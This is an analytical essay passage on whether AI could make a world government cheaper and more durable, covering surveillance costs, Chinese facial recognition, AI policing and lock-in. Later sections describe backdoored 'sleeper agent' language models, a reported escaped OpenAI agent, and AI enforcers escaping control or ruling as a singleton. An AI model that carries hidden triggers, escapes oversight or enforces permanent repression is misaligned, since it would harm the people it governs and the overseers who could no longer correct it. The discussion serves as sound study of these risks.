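AI might make it much cheaper for a world government to monitor people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for some 16 million people, or one for every 180. A world government with the same ratio would need about 46 million, not counting informers. Machines could do most of the reading and listening instead. People speak around 16,000 words a day, so transcripts of everything that 8.3 billion people said would come to about 180 trillion tokens a day. At 10 cents per million tokens, a normal price for a small language model in 2025,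 reading them all would cost about $6.5 billion a year. The United States alone spends roughly $100 billion a year on intelligence.

Recording and transcribing the speech would cost much more, and the government would have to deal with the system's mistakes. Suppose one person in a million is plotting against the government, and the software catches 90 percent of plotters but wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. It would flag about 7,500 plotters and 830,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 of those flagged would be guilty. The government could arrest them all, but if it cared about justice, it would need an enormous staff or much better software to identify the guilty.

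The best evidence on policing comes from China. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that local governments bought more facial recognition after political unrest. They used the weather to test whether it worked, since people are more likely to protest on fine days. Fine weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than elsewhere. This is good evidence that AI can help suppress protest, but it comes from a country whose government already had a large and obedient police force.

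AI has so far brought modest gains in tax collection. French officials used image-recognition software to find undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs, and by August 2022 a trial in nine departments had found more than 20,000, worth about €10 million in tax. In the Netherlands, however, tax officials wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring model that took nationality into account, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Automation let the Dutch tax authority repeat one bad judgement thousands of times, and a world tax office could do the same on a far larger scale.

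Translation is probably the easiest part. The European Union runs a machine-translation service for its 24 official languages, and the Indian government has built one called Bhashini for the 22 languages listed in its constitution. A world parliament could use similar systems today. But people who understand each other may still want separate governments. Most supporters of Catalan independence speak fluent Spanish, and Scotland and England share a language. Good translation may also remove a source of unity, because citizens would no longer need to learn a common language.

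Soldiers are much harder to replace with machines. The US Army's 2006 manual on counterinsurgency recommended at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants of a hostile area. If the whole world were hostile, that ratio would require about 166 million people, while all the world's armies together have fewer than 30 million on active duty. Drones and software already help armies find and hit distant targets, but no country polices a conquered city mainly with machines. Until one can, a world government without broad consent would need far more soldiers than the world now has.

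### Cheaper government for small states too

Separate countries could make all of these savings too. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, cheaper government favours more and smaller countries. If AI cut the fixed cost of a government to a quarter, the efficient number of countries would double, from ten to 20 in the earlier example. Better translation and services suited to local needs might make people mind a distant government less, which would favour fewer, larger countries. But after such a fall in costs, a single world government would be efficient only if people minded a distant government about 200 times less than before.

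Estonia shows how cheap administration can help a small country. It has fewer than 1.4 million people, and nearly all of them file their taxes online, on forms the government has already mostly filled in. Finland and Iceland use the same software to exchange data between public offices, so the three countries share an expensive system while keeping separate governments. Small languages can benefit too. Iceland has worked with OpenAI since 2023 to make the company's models better at Icelandic, which reduces the pressure on Icelanders to use English with their computers.

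AI also helps weaker states fight. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at several air bases with 117 small drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia in lorries. One of the bases was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. According to Ukraine's security service, drones that lost their signal switched to AI guidance. Distance, which used to protect the centre of a large empire from the people at its edge, did little to protect Russia from this attack.

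Separatists could use AI for work that once needed a government's staff, such as drafting laws or planning a currency. Encrypted messaging makes it harder to stop them from organizing, because only the sender and receiver can read the messages. More than two billion people use it through WhatsApp. A government can still examine who talks to whom, or require software that reads messages on the phone before encryption, and AI makes both methods more useful. Whether separatists or the government gain more depends partly on whether citizens control their own devices.

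Alesina and Spolaore also model governments that maximize revenue but must keep a fraction δ of each country's people reasonably satisfied. The number of countries is then proportional to the square root of δ. With the same figures as in the ten-country example, rulers create ten countries if they must satisfy half the people and one if they must satisfy only one person in 200. In this model, AI that made government cheaper would increase the number of countries, but AI that let rulers do without people's consent would reduce it. The same technology could therefore lead to more countries in a democratic world and fewer in a despotic one.

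Economists can already measure some of these effects, such as extra tax revenue or fewer protests. Nobody has measured how much AI has changed the total cost of running a country, and no country has merged with another or broken up because of it.

### Whether an order run by AI could last

Past empires mostly shrank within a century or two. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI able to do all human work would make it technically possible, though not necessarily likely, for an institution to last millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

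They argue that an institution's founders could write down their aims in great detail and store AI systems that understood those aims and could judge new cases as the founders would have. Computers can copy such information exactly, compare the copies and repair any that have changed. AI workers would run the institution, and other AIs would check them against the stored originals. They also argue that if the institution had most of the world's economic and military power behind it, neither rebels nor competitors could overthrow it.

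The copying step is convincing. If each of 11 copies has an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupted between checks, the chance that a majority are corrupted at once is about one in two billion. But the copies would not fail independently if they shared a design flaw. A shared flaw with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a collapse would end the institution after 1,000 years on average, however many copies it kept. Getting the aims and the systems right at the start is therefore harder than preserving them.

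*Succession.* Empires often broke up when a ruler died, as Alexander the Great's did after 323 BC. Clear rules help. *Delivering Stability* (Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell, 2014) found that European monarchs between 1000 and 1800 were less likely to lose their thrones where the eldest son inherited. Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that succession was also the main weakness of the totalitarian governments that survived the Second World War. Stalin and Mao never lost power, but their successors believed less strongly in the system and could compare it with richer, freer countries. An AI system that carried out a dead founder's instructions would remove this weakness, and a world government would have no freer neighbours. William MacAskill added in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that much longer lives could have a similar effect, because death has always limited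 how long powerful people could impose their values. Even so, somebody would have to decide what the founder's instructions mean in cases that nobody foresaw, and that could lead to conflicts like those over succession.

*Disloyal officials.* The frontier general An Lushan nearly destroyed China's Tang dynasty in AD 755 with an army the emperor had given him. AI officials would have no families to enrich, and their makers could test them before giving them any power. But a test may not reveal what a system will do later. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Somebody who had planted a hidden instruction in every AI official could take the whole government at once, rather than the single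 province a disloyal governor could usually take.

*Revolt.* AI could reduce this danger more than the other three. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The Stasi had watched the opposition for years, and armed police and troops were ready, but they let the march go ahead. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Surveillance had not been enough, because the government also needed people willing to shoot the protesters. Reliable AI police and soldiers would not refuse to shoot, and if machines did the work, a general strike would not hurt the government much either.

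A world state would have no outside rivals on Earth, with or without AI. But a government that had not yet unified the world would face rivals with their own AI, so AI would protect it from them only if it had a lead in AI.

### When the enforcers escape control

If a government relied on AI for its police, army and administration, those systems might follow aims of their own, a danger no earlier empire faced. OpenAI's escaped agent was a small example, and the company stopped the training. A ruler whose whole army consisted of such systems might not be able to stop them. The Straits Times reports that Britain's AI Security Institute judges current safety methods to have "significant limitations" and sees no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. OpenAI warns that even perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that has the aims its makers intended, might be beyond human control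 if it were far beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

This danger could cancel the gains in durability. An empire with a 1 in 200 chance of collapse each year would last 200 years on average. If that risk were divided equally among succession, officials, revolt and outside rivals, a world state facing the same risks except rivals would last about 267 years. If AI removed the other three causes but had a 1 in 100 chance each year of escaping control, the average would fall to 100 years. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, the average would be 10,000 years. The lock-in argument holds only if the risk of AI escaping control is close to zero, and nobody can show that today.

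Rulers could lower the risk of machines getting out of control by keeping people in charge of the most important decisions, but those people could then refuse orders, as the security forces in Leipzig did in effect. If the United States and China both kept to a strong form of the understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI, soldiers would take part in every decision to use force, and could refuse their own government's orders as well as prevent accidents.

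An AI that escaped human control might stop obeying the people who had set it up but still keep the world under one authority. Bostrom would count that as a singleton if nobody could threaten the AI's rule.

### Wendt's unstable despotism

Wendt claims that a world state without equal recognition would break up, but this depends mainly on the cost of guarding people who resist. The claim fits the past fairly well, because guards cost money and had to come from the population. AI could change both. If machines could watch and punish people at little cost, resentment might last forever without becoming a political force. Hegel's argument that recognition from slaves leaves a master dissatisfied does little to support Wendt here, because the members of a small ruling group with an army of machines could recognize one another, as slaveholders did.

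Wendt could reply that if AI systems became subjects who wanted recognition themselves, their rulers would depend on them as masters depend on slaves, and his argument would apply again. His conclusion still would not follow, because the AI systems might win recognition for themselves and leave human beings without it. If AI systems do not become such subjects, they can obey indefinitely without wanting anything in return.

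Reliable AI enforcement could therefore make a world empire without equal rights permanent rather than temporary. In that case, even someone who accepted the rest of Wendt's theory could not conclude that the final order would be just.
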